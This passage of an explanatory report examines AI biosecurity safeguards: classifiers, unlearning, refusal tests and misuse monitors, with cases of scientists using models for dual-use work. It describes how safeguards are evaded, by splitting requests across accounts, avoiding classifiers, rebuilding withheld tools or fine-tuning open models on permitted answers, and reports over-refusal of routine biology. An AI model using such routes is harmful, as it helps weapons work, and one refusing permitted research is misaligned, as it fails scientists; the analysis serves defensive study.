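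Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the human participants had written during the eleven months and look for harmful biology. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in attacking the models, which left 62 from other users. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse.

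This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an automated review, like a classifier, can miss a well-disguised request. The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. It also took place as much as a year after some of the conversations, so anyone who had obtained dangerous instructions could have had them for that long.

In the same risk report, Anthropic said that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The company checked the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz comments that if somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had avoided them rather than fooled them. Anthropic worries that it may have other gaps like the one in its contractor platforms.

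Tests of a classifier's accuracy don't count the harmful exchanges that never reach it. Suppose a classifier misses 1 per cent of the harmful exchanges it checks, but 2 per cent of harmful exchanges never reach it. The total missed is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or almost 3 per cent, so making the classifier perfect would remove only about a third of the failures. An attacker who knows about the unmonitored route can avoid the classifier, however accurate it is.

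A developer that disables a capability has fewer safeguards to keep running, because the change is in the model's weights and applies on every platform. Its systems could still fail, for example by giving ordinary users a specialist version of the model with the capability intact.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with its layers separated

A classifier may be off or beaten, so the model's behavior without one matters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides a rare public measurement of this. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions with the same underlying model but different combinations of safeguards.

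In one test, the model was asked to work as an agent and get around the checks companies use to avoid filling orders for dangerous DNA. The table shows how often each version refused.

| Version | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0 |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1 |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100 |
| Full production safeguards | 100 |

With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never did. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that a user could apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

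The model's own refusals had nearly disappeared, but SecureBio only saw this when it tested the model without its classifiers. Testing the finished product alone would have missed it, because the classifiers blocked every request to every version with production safeguards throughout the assessment. SecureBio argues that refusals still matter because attackers may get past the classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted users. Developers can also switch them off by accident, as Anthropic did on its contractor platforms.

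The 100 per cent figures show only that the safeguards recognised the requests in this test. The UK institute measures how well safeguards work when a determined attacker tries to disguise such requests.

The results also confirm that OpenAI had left the capability in the model. The version without biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on the same task. With classifiers off, the first version scored about 61 per cent on the questions it agreed to answer in a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6 per cent. Anyone who got past both the classifiers and the refusals would therefore get a good deal of help.

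### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows what detection can achieve in practice. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity better | Blocked every exchange about the grant application | Anthropic investigated and found a platform giving dozens of scientists covert access |
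| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let it through | Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venom toxins | Largely let it through | The researcher built tools that could produce painkillers or paralysing agents |
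| Redesigning other toxins | Largely let it through | The researcher asked Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports |

The chikungunya case is the best example of detection working. A classifier blocked a single kind of request, and the block led investigators to a network of users. The work was planned for a military research institute, which made Anthropic more suspicious. A model with no knowledge of virology would also have protected against the request, but its developer might never have learned about the network.

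In the bird flu case, the classifiers limited the damage but did not stop the project. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model could have given.

The classifiers let the other three projects through largely by design. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these projects came from professionals studying new compounds or ways to weaken a virus. The orthopoxvirus application, for example, proposed deleting a gene that helps the virus evade immunity, but knowledge from that work could also help someone strengthen a virus. Like Wybitul, Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine a scientist's intent. It thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, supported by stored records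 and information about accounts and institutions.

Anthropic had already used such information to ban the accounts in the two toxin cases, which were using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Investigators also used it to link the orthopoxvirus account to a group of accounts that the company had banned earlier.

In any of these cases, the company has to decide which science looks suspicious. In ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, called this an uncomfortable position for AI companies because they make value judgments for society without democratic oversight.

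### Users who come back

The chikungunya case also shows that a ban may achieve little. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 and shared its findings with other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through new accounts under new identities. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its reports. For biology questions that Claude would refuse, the platform also used more permissive models from other companies.

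This weakens the argument that a poor monitor is enough. If Greenblatt's attacker can return after every ban and keep the earlier answers, 100 queries will lead to about five bans on average. The attacker can then continue the project by opening about five new accounts, unless a new account requires the proof of identity that Greenblatt proposed.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because Anthropic can describe only the users it found. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The search suggests that the five cases weren't isolated, but how many similar users went undetected is still unknown.

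Outside biology, Anthropic's September report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group split its work across many sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development. The case fits the UK institute's finding that protection is weaker where developers have invested less.

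### Repairing a failure

The developer of a hosted model can fix its safeguards quickly because it controls every copy. Once the developer updates the system on its servers, no one can use the old version.

SecureBio reported its findings about GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October 2026, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. These restored the model's own refusals, so even a failure inside the model needn't take long to fix.

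Careful changes to a classifier can take longer. Loosening Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks, including expert consultation and new tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer can tighten a classifier much faster if it is willing to block some legitimate requests, because it can block a whole subject first and work out the exceptions later. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

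A quick repair helps only after someone finds the fault. Anthropic's contractor gap lasted eleven months because nobody knew about it, whereas SecureBio reported the missing refusals four days after it received the model. How long a failure lasts may depend more on how well a company checks its safeguards than on how easily it can change them.

None of this helps once the weights are public or stolen. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a developer can't patch jailbreaks in an open-weight model because it no longer hosts the model. A better classifier might protect the developer's next hosted model, but it wouldn't change existing copies of the open one. Davies said in a talk that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and experts need to spend the time only once because the weakness is permanent.

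Detection on a hosted model also can't stop a user from switching to an open-weight model with similar abilities. The institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable hosted models can still create an "adaptation buffer", which is time for governments and other defenders to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

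## What each defence costs legitimate users

Disabling a dangerous capability may also make the model worse at related subjects that legitimate users ask about. If the developer relies on detection instead, a classifier sometimes blocks people who mean no harm.

Researchers usually measure the damage from unlearning by the change in a model's MMLU score, which is often small. But MMLU averages over many subjects, so the change can be small even when scores drop steeply in the subjects closest to the deleted one, as happened with RMU.

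### Deleting Perl but keeping Python and Bash

Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, directly measured the damage to related skills in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They wanted a method that a developer could apply to a finished model after tests had found a dangerous capability, and that would withstand attempts to restore the capability while leaving related skills intact. No method they tried met all these requirements.

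Their main experiment closely resembles the COBOL ban. They tried to remove the ability to write Perl, an older programming language, from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They wanted the model to keep its ability to write Python and Bash, a language for giving a computer commands. They ran the model's programs against tests, because a damaged model can keep writing plausible Perl long after its programs stop working. They allowed the success rates for Python and Bash to fall by less than 10 percentage points each.

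One closely monitored run applied RMU to all 36 layers. The original model's Perl programs passed 93.9 per cent of the time. This rate declined slowly for most of the run, then fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent between steps 367 and 373. RepNoise caused an even sharper fall, and in each of eight runs a large part of it came in a single step. A developer who hopes to stop the run after the model has lost its ability to write Perl, but before its Bash gets worse, could miss the right moment between two routine checks.

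The probability a model gives to correct Perl answers is faster to measure than running programs at every step, but it turned out to be a poor guide to how much working Perl the model had lost. When that probability had fallen by the same amount, models treated with the unlearning method NPO had lost 8 to 15 per cent of their working Perl, while those treated with RepNoise had lost 76 to 93 per cent.

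Later in the RepNoise runs, the success rate on Bash was down by 20 to 25 percentage points, more than twice the limit. Proud and Fram also tried to stop RMU automatically as soon as it had removed enough Perl ability, but three of five runs damaged Bash too much before reaching that point. They then added Bash to the retain set in five new runs, and all five still damaged Bash too much first.

Changing a single layer was much gentler. The success rate on Perl fell gradually, and each of five runs had a point at which it had fallen far enough while everything else stayed within the limits. When more layers were edited, at most two runs out of five had such a point. However, the required drop was only a little over half of the original success rate, and the researchers chose the stopping points afterwards from saved copies of the model.

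These clean edits didn't harm honest users as the deep edits did, but they didn't last either. Fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five models. If an edit had lowered the Perl success rate from 94 to 41 per cent, for instance, this fine-tuning would have brought it back to at least 67 per cent.

Proud and Fram also tested four methods that first look for the weights or internal features responsible for particular knowledge. None clearly beat untargeted editing. One lowered a smaller model's accuracy on facts about film directors from 90 per cent to between 66 and 70 per cent before it began to damage the model's knowledge of other facts about films.

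### Facts that remained and edits that vanished

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions. It refused all 159 test questions, including one about the capital of Canada. They then had a smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the trained model a yes-or-no question about each. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the trained model picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model.

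This shows that the model could still recognise the facts, but an attacker would have gained nothing from that. Over all 159 questions, the method found the right answer 83.7 per cent of the time, while taking the smaller model's most frequent suggestion would have been right 85.2 per cent of the time.

RMU gave a worse result for the developer. The deepest edits sharply reduced the models' accuracy at choosing the right completion of a geographical statement, to between 47 and 60 per cent, but the same models identified the right answer for every fact tested in yes-or-no form. All 24 versions of RMU in this experiment also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed, so honest users would have had a less capable model that could still recognise the facts.

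A developer might try to limit the damage by making very small edits, but these can disappear when they save the model. Training usually stores each weight with more digits than the released version does. Near a weight of 0.0123, the values the released format can store are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding cancels a change of 0.00001 but not one of 0.0001. In two early Perl runs, the effect on the probability of correct answers was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved models than in the versions in training.

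Rounding can also weaken an attack. It undid 82 per cent of the Perl ability recovered by the gentlest attack, but attacks that changed the weights more kept almost all their gains. So a developer can't rely on rounding as a defence, and has to test the exact version that people will download.

The study is limited by its use of Perl and geography as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and by its models, which ranged from 67 million to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Several results come from exploratory runs or a single run. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model can't by itself justify releasing its weights today. They didn't test data filtering, but they suggest that confining a subject to removable weights during training might allow it to be removed more cleanly.

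### Why dual-use subjects are harder to separate

Dangerous and useful biology overlap. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that couldn't help anyone handle a pathogen or a toxin would be of little use for developing such vaccines or drugs.

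*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning. Training that changes the weights behind a hazardous answer therefore also changes weights that harmless answers depend on.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much this sharing matters. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, varying the share of training steps that used selective gradient masking from none to all. More masking kept biology more separate from other subjects inside the model. They then applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to all six models.

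For the same loss of biology knowledge, the model with the most overlap lost about four times as much on other subjects as the best-separated models under two of the unlearning methods, and about 1.3 times as much under the third. Losses were larger in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in more distant subjects, partly because the retain set didn't include those three. Masking may have changed the models in other ways, and RMU caused only very small losses in every model. Still, the text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so how a model stores knowledge seems to affect how much else it loses when a developer removes part of that knowledge.

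Barez and colleagues point out that a model can build a harmful skill from harmless knowledge, such as an attack on a computer system from basic programming concepts. Removing the skill would then mean removing some of that harmless knowledge. The loss could also make honest users less safe, because a model that doesn't understand a kind of security flaw may fail to notice it or avoid it.

In published tests, filtering does less damage than many forms of unlearning, but it also has to remove dangerous knowledge that overlaps with useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive security. In biology, Wei and O'Brien's disagreement about filtering was largely about how much useful science it would remove along with the dangerous material.

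### Five thousand harmless blocks for nine harmful ones

Detection leaves the model's abilities alone, but almost everyone it stops may be innocent. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and ten of them are malicious. Its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the harmless exchanges, the share of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues reported their final system would refuse. The number of harmless exchanges it blocks each day is

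9,999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

The service blocks about 556 harmless exchanges for every malicious one it blocks.

The classifier still works well. About one exchange in a million is malicious, and a blocked exchange is about 1,800 times more likely to be malicious than one picked at random. But to block only one harmless exchange for each malicious one, the classifier could block no more than about one in 1.1 million harmless exchanges.

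A second reviewer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it looks only at the blocked exchanges, confirms 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless ones. If the two stages err independently, their catch rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates, according to *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers the same problem in automated security testing. If the second reviewer is the same model with a different prompt, it may repeat the first one's mistakes. The last row of the table assumes that the second reviewer copies the first verdict half the time.

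| Review | Malicious exchanges blocked per day | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Harmless blocks per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 9 | 5,000 | 556 |
| With an independent reviewer | 8.1 | 100 | 12 |
| With a reviewer that copies half the verdicts | 8.55 | 2,550 | 298 |

The independent reviewer spares 4,900 harmless exchanges a day and lets about one more malicious exchange through. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm one malicious exchange can do.

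Anthropic's 0.05 per cent figure already comes from two stages, a probe and a classifier, so the reviewer in the table would be a third stage.

If human reviewers took two minutes over each exchange, checking 5,000 would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working an eight-hour day. They couldn't do this while users waited for an answer, so human review usually comes too late to unblock the answer, though it can keep an honest user from being banned or reported to the authorities.

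The wrong blocks are also spread unevenly across topics. If 1 per cent of the exchanges were about biology and all the wrong blocks were in that group, the classifier would block one in 20 harmless biology exchanges.

### BioTIER and harmless biology questions

SecureBio built a test that measures this burden on biologists. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 questions written by 15 experts and divided into three tiers. A model should refuse to answer the 249 most dangerous questions for general users. The 149 in the middle tier concern research that could be misused, and a model should answer them only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them for anyone. Many of these are deliberately about sensitive subjects such as virology and biosafety.

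Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models every question ten times. They counted an answer as a refusal if it replaced the requested information with generalities. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. Anthropic's most heavily protected models answered the fewest, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 also refused the largest share of the questions that models should refuse, 96.4 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent.

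Stronger protection often came with more refusals of harmless questions, but it doesn't have to. When the team retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, the model refused 73.5 per cent of the questions it should refuse, up from 45.5 per cent, and answered almost as many harmless ones as before. The harmless questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were mostly close to the line between safe and dangerous, so their scores overstate how often they would refuse questions about ordinary biology.

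SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the harmless questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7 per cent on 5 November, equivalent to 28 more questions out of 144. The model still refused about 99 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Over roughly the same period, xAI's Grok 4.7 kept answering nearly all the harmless questions, but the share of risky questions it refused fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent.

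Both changes came from blocks by the system around the model, which suggests that the companies had adjusted their safeguards. Opus 5.5's improvement shows that a developer can quickly reduce what legitimate users lose to detection, but also that the loss had been high. Even after the change, the model left more than four in ten harmless questions unanswered.

BioTIER uses single questions, but scientists increasingly give models whole tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. The combinations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of 61 routine tasks based on published research, and between 1 and 62 per cent of 46 invented tasks that hid a biological danger. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones.

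Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent. The filters seemed to react to alarming words. One routine task asked for molecules that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research, while one of the dangerous tasks looked like ordinary protein production unless the agent examined an attached file. Wintermute and colleagues stress that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so some refusals may reflect a cautious policy rather than a mistake.

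Classifiers that anyone can download can do even worse on this kind of work. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that one of them, Llama Guard 4, caught 76 per cent of threats but refused 55 per cent of legitimate research. A refusal by this classifier therefore multiplies the odds that a request is a threat by only about 1.4 (0.76 / 0.55), compared with 1,800 in the worked example. Part of the gap arises because legitimate research is harder to distinguish from weapons research than most ordinary traffic is.

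Results also vary with the questions and the setup. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses matched sets of harmless, borderline and dual-use prompts. Among nine models that reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts, refusals of harmless ones ranged from 3 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 91 per cent for Kimi K2.6. Yet Kimi K2.6 answered about 98 per cent or more of BioTIER's harmless questions. A single test can therefore be very misleading about how much a safeguard hinders biologists.

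### Who can get the lost help back

When a classifier blocks someone by mistake, they usually have other options. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that in the company's apps, a less capable model normally answers instead and the user sees a notice about the switch. The user can also reword the message, report the mistake or, for defensive security work, apply for verification. BioTIER counts a block as a refusal, so its scores may overstate the loss for people who get a usable answer from the weaker model.

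Some users still lose out despite these remedies. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can block users for words they never typed. Customers also pay for some blocked requests, including those the biology classifier stops before the model answers. Anthropic says it charges for these to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but legitimate users are charged too.

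Verified access mainly helps people whose employers qualify. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers less restricted access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A student or an independent researcher may have no comparable way to get the restrictions eased.

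Detection also reduces users' privacy somewhat, because developers often need to keep records to investigate misuse. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 came with a requirement to retain data for 30 days. He still defends the model's broad safeguards, which sent users to a weaker model 5 per cent of the time. He argues that Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable 5 without them, so users would realistically have had the weaker model all the time. This is a fair defence for most users, but less so for biologists, because Fable 5 at first blocked almost all their work.

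When a developer deletes a skill, nobody has to keep records or prove who they are, but nobody can appeal either, because the skill is gone for everyone. The loss may also be harder to notice than a blocked request, which comes with a notice. Someone whose model has become worse at Bash may just get a script that fails and never learn why. A specialist can train the skill back into an open-weight model, but so can an attacker. Only the developer can restore it in a hosted model, by offering another version.

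The damage to neighbouring skills can also affect more people than wrongful blocking does. Suppose 1 per cent of the service's 10 million daily exchanges asked for Bash scripts. If removing Perl lowered the success rate for Bash by 20 percentage points, as RepNoise did, 20,000 more scripts would fail each day, four times the number of harmless exchanges that the classifier blocks. This is only an illustration, because real requests differ from test problems, but it shows how a deletion that looks narrow can cause many legitimate requests to fail.

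Deleting dangerous knowledge harms legitimate users much less when almost none of them need it and the developer can remove it without removing other knowledge. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend both keeping BioTIER's most dangerous tier out of training data entirely and refusing questions about it. They would keep the middle tier and give verified researchers access, because too many researchers need it to justify deletion.

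## When the missing help comes from outside the model

Disabling a capability changes what one model knows, and detection checks what passes through one company's service. Someone planning misuse can also use documents, search engines, other models and other accounts, so the missing help may come from a source that neither defence covers.

### Reading what the model was never taught

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first stated this objection to removal clearly in *UnUnlearning*. They pointed out that language models can learn from the prompt, so if a user explains a forbidden idea in terms the model still understands, the model can reason about the idea as if it had never been removed.

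The paper's example is a model that knows a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still keeps "cat", "big" and "striped" because it needs them for other animals. A user can then restore the concept in one sentence by describing a tiger as a big striped cat. Removing "striped" too would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

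Unlearning can at best leave a model as if it had never read the material, and even a model that never read it can use a definition supplied in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues therefore concluded that developers would still have to filter what goes into and comes out of a model. They ran no experiment to test this, and their example, a definition of a tiger, is much shorter than a laboratory protocol. But the *Deep Ignorance* models, whose training data had been filtered, later did nearly as well as a model trained on unfiltered data when the prompt supplied the facts.

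Some unlearning methods do make a model worse at using information in its prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested whether a small Google model could answer questions about removed facts when the prompt contained them. Existing methods lowered its performance by 15.5 to 100 per cent. The paper treats this as a defect because honest users expect a model to use the documents they give it, though a developer worried about weapons might welcome the effect.

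A model may also rebuild a harmful skill from the harmless knowledge it still has. A developer can list facts to remove but can't easily list every combination of the remaining facts that would restore the skill. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect, though they don't report a case of this.

### Policing what a model reads

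Removal therefore seems to face a dilemma. A developer that can reliably spot dangerous material in everything the model reads can probably spot dangerous questions and answers too, so it has little need to remove anything. If it can't reliably spot that material, an attacker can restore what the developer removed.

The dilemma is less serious for a hosted model than it sounds, because real monitors catch some attempts at misuse and miss others. An attacker may need only a short, disguised question to get help from a model that has the knowledge. If the model lacks it, the attacker has to supply the material, which gives a classifier much more to detect. To use invented figures, suppose a classifier catches 60 per cent of disguised questions on a subject and 90 per cent of prompts containing a technical document about it. Removing the knowledge would then cut the share of attempts that get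 through from 40 to 10 per cent, with no change to the classifier. This advantage would disappear if attackers could disguise documents as easily as questions.

The dilemma is serious for open-weight models. Anyone who runs one can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers, and the developer has no way of knowing, as Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

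### What looking things up costs an attacker

Defenders of removal can reply that looking things up still takes work. The attacker has to find the right documents, judge whether they are correct and notice what they leave out. A novice may not know what to search for, and using a hosted service to search leaves a record. Laboratory work also takes skills that people learn through practice and seldom write down in full.

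Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute partly supports this reply. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The internet-only group could look things up, so access to documents doesn't replace a model's help.

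The result doesn't show which part of the model's help mattered. If it was specialised knowledge, filtering would remove much of the advantage. But if it was the ability to read, select and explain information, a filtered model with a search engine might help nearly as much.

The point about tacit skill has weakened. Transformer also reports that the institute found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. Although a model can't handle the equipment, it can help a beginner work out what went wrong. Filtering might still make a difference, because good troubleshooting draws on scattered details that a beginner wouldn't know to supply.

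### Requests that look harmless one by one

Detection has a similar problem, because most of the work in a harmful project can look ordinary. Under the COBOL ban, a user might ask a strong hosted model to design a payroll program in plain words, one part at a time, and then have a weaker model that knows COBOL write the code. The exchanges with the hosted model would contain no COBOL.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of a person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. That person had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

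The team collected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak open-weight models usually got wrong. GPT-5 refused almost all of them and answered only 1.3 per cent correctly. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, accuracy rose to 50.6 per cent. The best of four ordinary jailbreaks reached only 18.7 per cent. Against several models with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting, so splitting matters most for models with the strongest safeguards.

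Split requests are also harder to detect. Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An openly available classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on split requests.

### What a user's history can show

A developer can look for the whole project by examining all of a user's requests. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. With the stronger of two models, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms rose sharply when attackers mixed in many harmless requests. Because harmful users are rare, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would probably flag mostly innocent people unless its threshold were very strict.

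*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports better results with about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agents' actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. The test was easier in one respect, because each transcript contained the whole project.

The team also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data at message 68. An alarm before message 25 would interrupt the agent before it commits to anything harmful, and one after message 68 would come too late to save the data. All 17 versions of the monitor were poor at raising the alarm within this window on split tasks. A monitor like this could help a company decide whom to ban, but the company couldn't count on it to stop the harm in time.

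Request history is also much less useful if the attacker spreads a project over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service can't solve this problem using its record of requests. If three accounts each ask for one part of a project, they may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. The service receives the same requests either way, so no monitor can tell from them which is true.

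If a monitor can't distinguish these requests from honest ones, it has to block both equally often. The 91 tasks in the study each needed about four pieces of help. If a monitor blocks 1 per cent of such requests at random, an attacker gets all four pieces with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. With one retry per blocked request, the probability rises to (1 − 0.01²)⁴, or 99.96 per cent.

Sun and colleagues tested ten defences and allowed each to block at most 1 per cent of honest requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

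A defence can do better against a single attempt if honest users keep long-lived accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can treat new accounts more strictly. This advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what gets blocked. The paper concludes that developers need something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or control over how people use the answers. Even the proof of identity that Greenblatt proposed wouldn't reveal what the same person asks another company's model.

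### Training a weaker model on permitted answers

An attacker can also use a hosted model's harmless answers to improve an open-weight model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a version of Llama that no longer refused requests, and tested it on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Their measure was

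share of gap recovered = (fine-tuned Llama − original Llama) / (jailbroken Claude − original Llama)

where each name stands for that model's score. If the original Llama scored 1, Claude 3 and the fine-tuned Llama 1.8, the share would be 0.8 / 2, or 40 per cent. The team measured 38.8 per cent. Training on chemistry textbooks or on Llama's own answers helped little or made the model worse, so most of the gain came from Claude.

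Stronger hosted models produced larger gains, and answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1 per cent of the same gap. In a separate comparison, safeguards that refused harmful questions reduced the gain by about a third, from 50.9 per cent of the gap when training on harmful answers to 33.7 per cent when training on permitted ones.

The exact figures are uncertain because a language model did the scoring. The model agreed with human experts 88 per cent of the time about which of two answers was better, but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted.

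Removing weapons knowledge from the hosted model might not help much, because the useful answers were about ordinary chemistry. Blocking ordinary chemistry would deprive honest users of many useful answers. Monitoring a user's history could reveal an unusual volume of similar questions, but a chemistry company might produce the same pattern. Greenblatt's reviewers, who read one query in 1,000, would see about five of an attacker's 5,000 queries, and all five would look innocent. After the training, the attacker no longer needs the hosted model, so banning them then would be too late.

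Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models vet users before giving them access to some scientific capabilities. They also suggest that, before release, developers of open-weight models test how much their models could gain from this kind of training, taking into account future, stronger hosted models. They don't expect either measure to be a complete solution.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool from its paper

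Some dangerous help may come from specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that a general AI model can help people choose these tools, run them and interpret the results, so testing each system alone may miss what the two can do together. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers built into the tools were ineffective against today's agents.

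A developer can instead withhold a tool's code and weights and let only approved people use it. But Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around such safeguards by modifying biological tools or building their own.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio published a direct test of this. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three published tools. Each agent had the training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours and no internet access. It made three attempts with the full paper about the tool and three with only the abstract. The scores below are averages over all four agents, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure.

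| Tool | Abstract only (%) | Full paper (%) | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool that designs molecules | 100.9 | 99.8 | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 84.5 | 92.2 | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

Withholding the molecule tool's code gave almost no protection for the function tested. But that function was easy to reproduce, because the score was based only on whether the generated molecules were chemically valid, and a valid molecule may have no biological effect.

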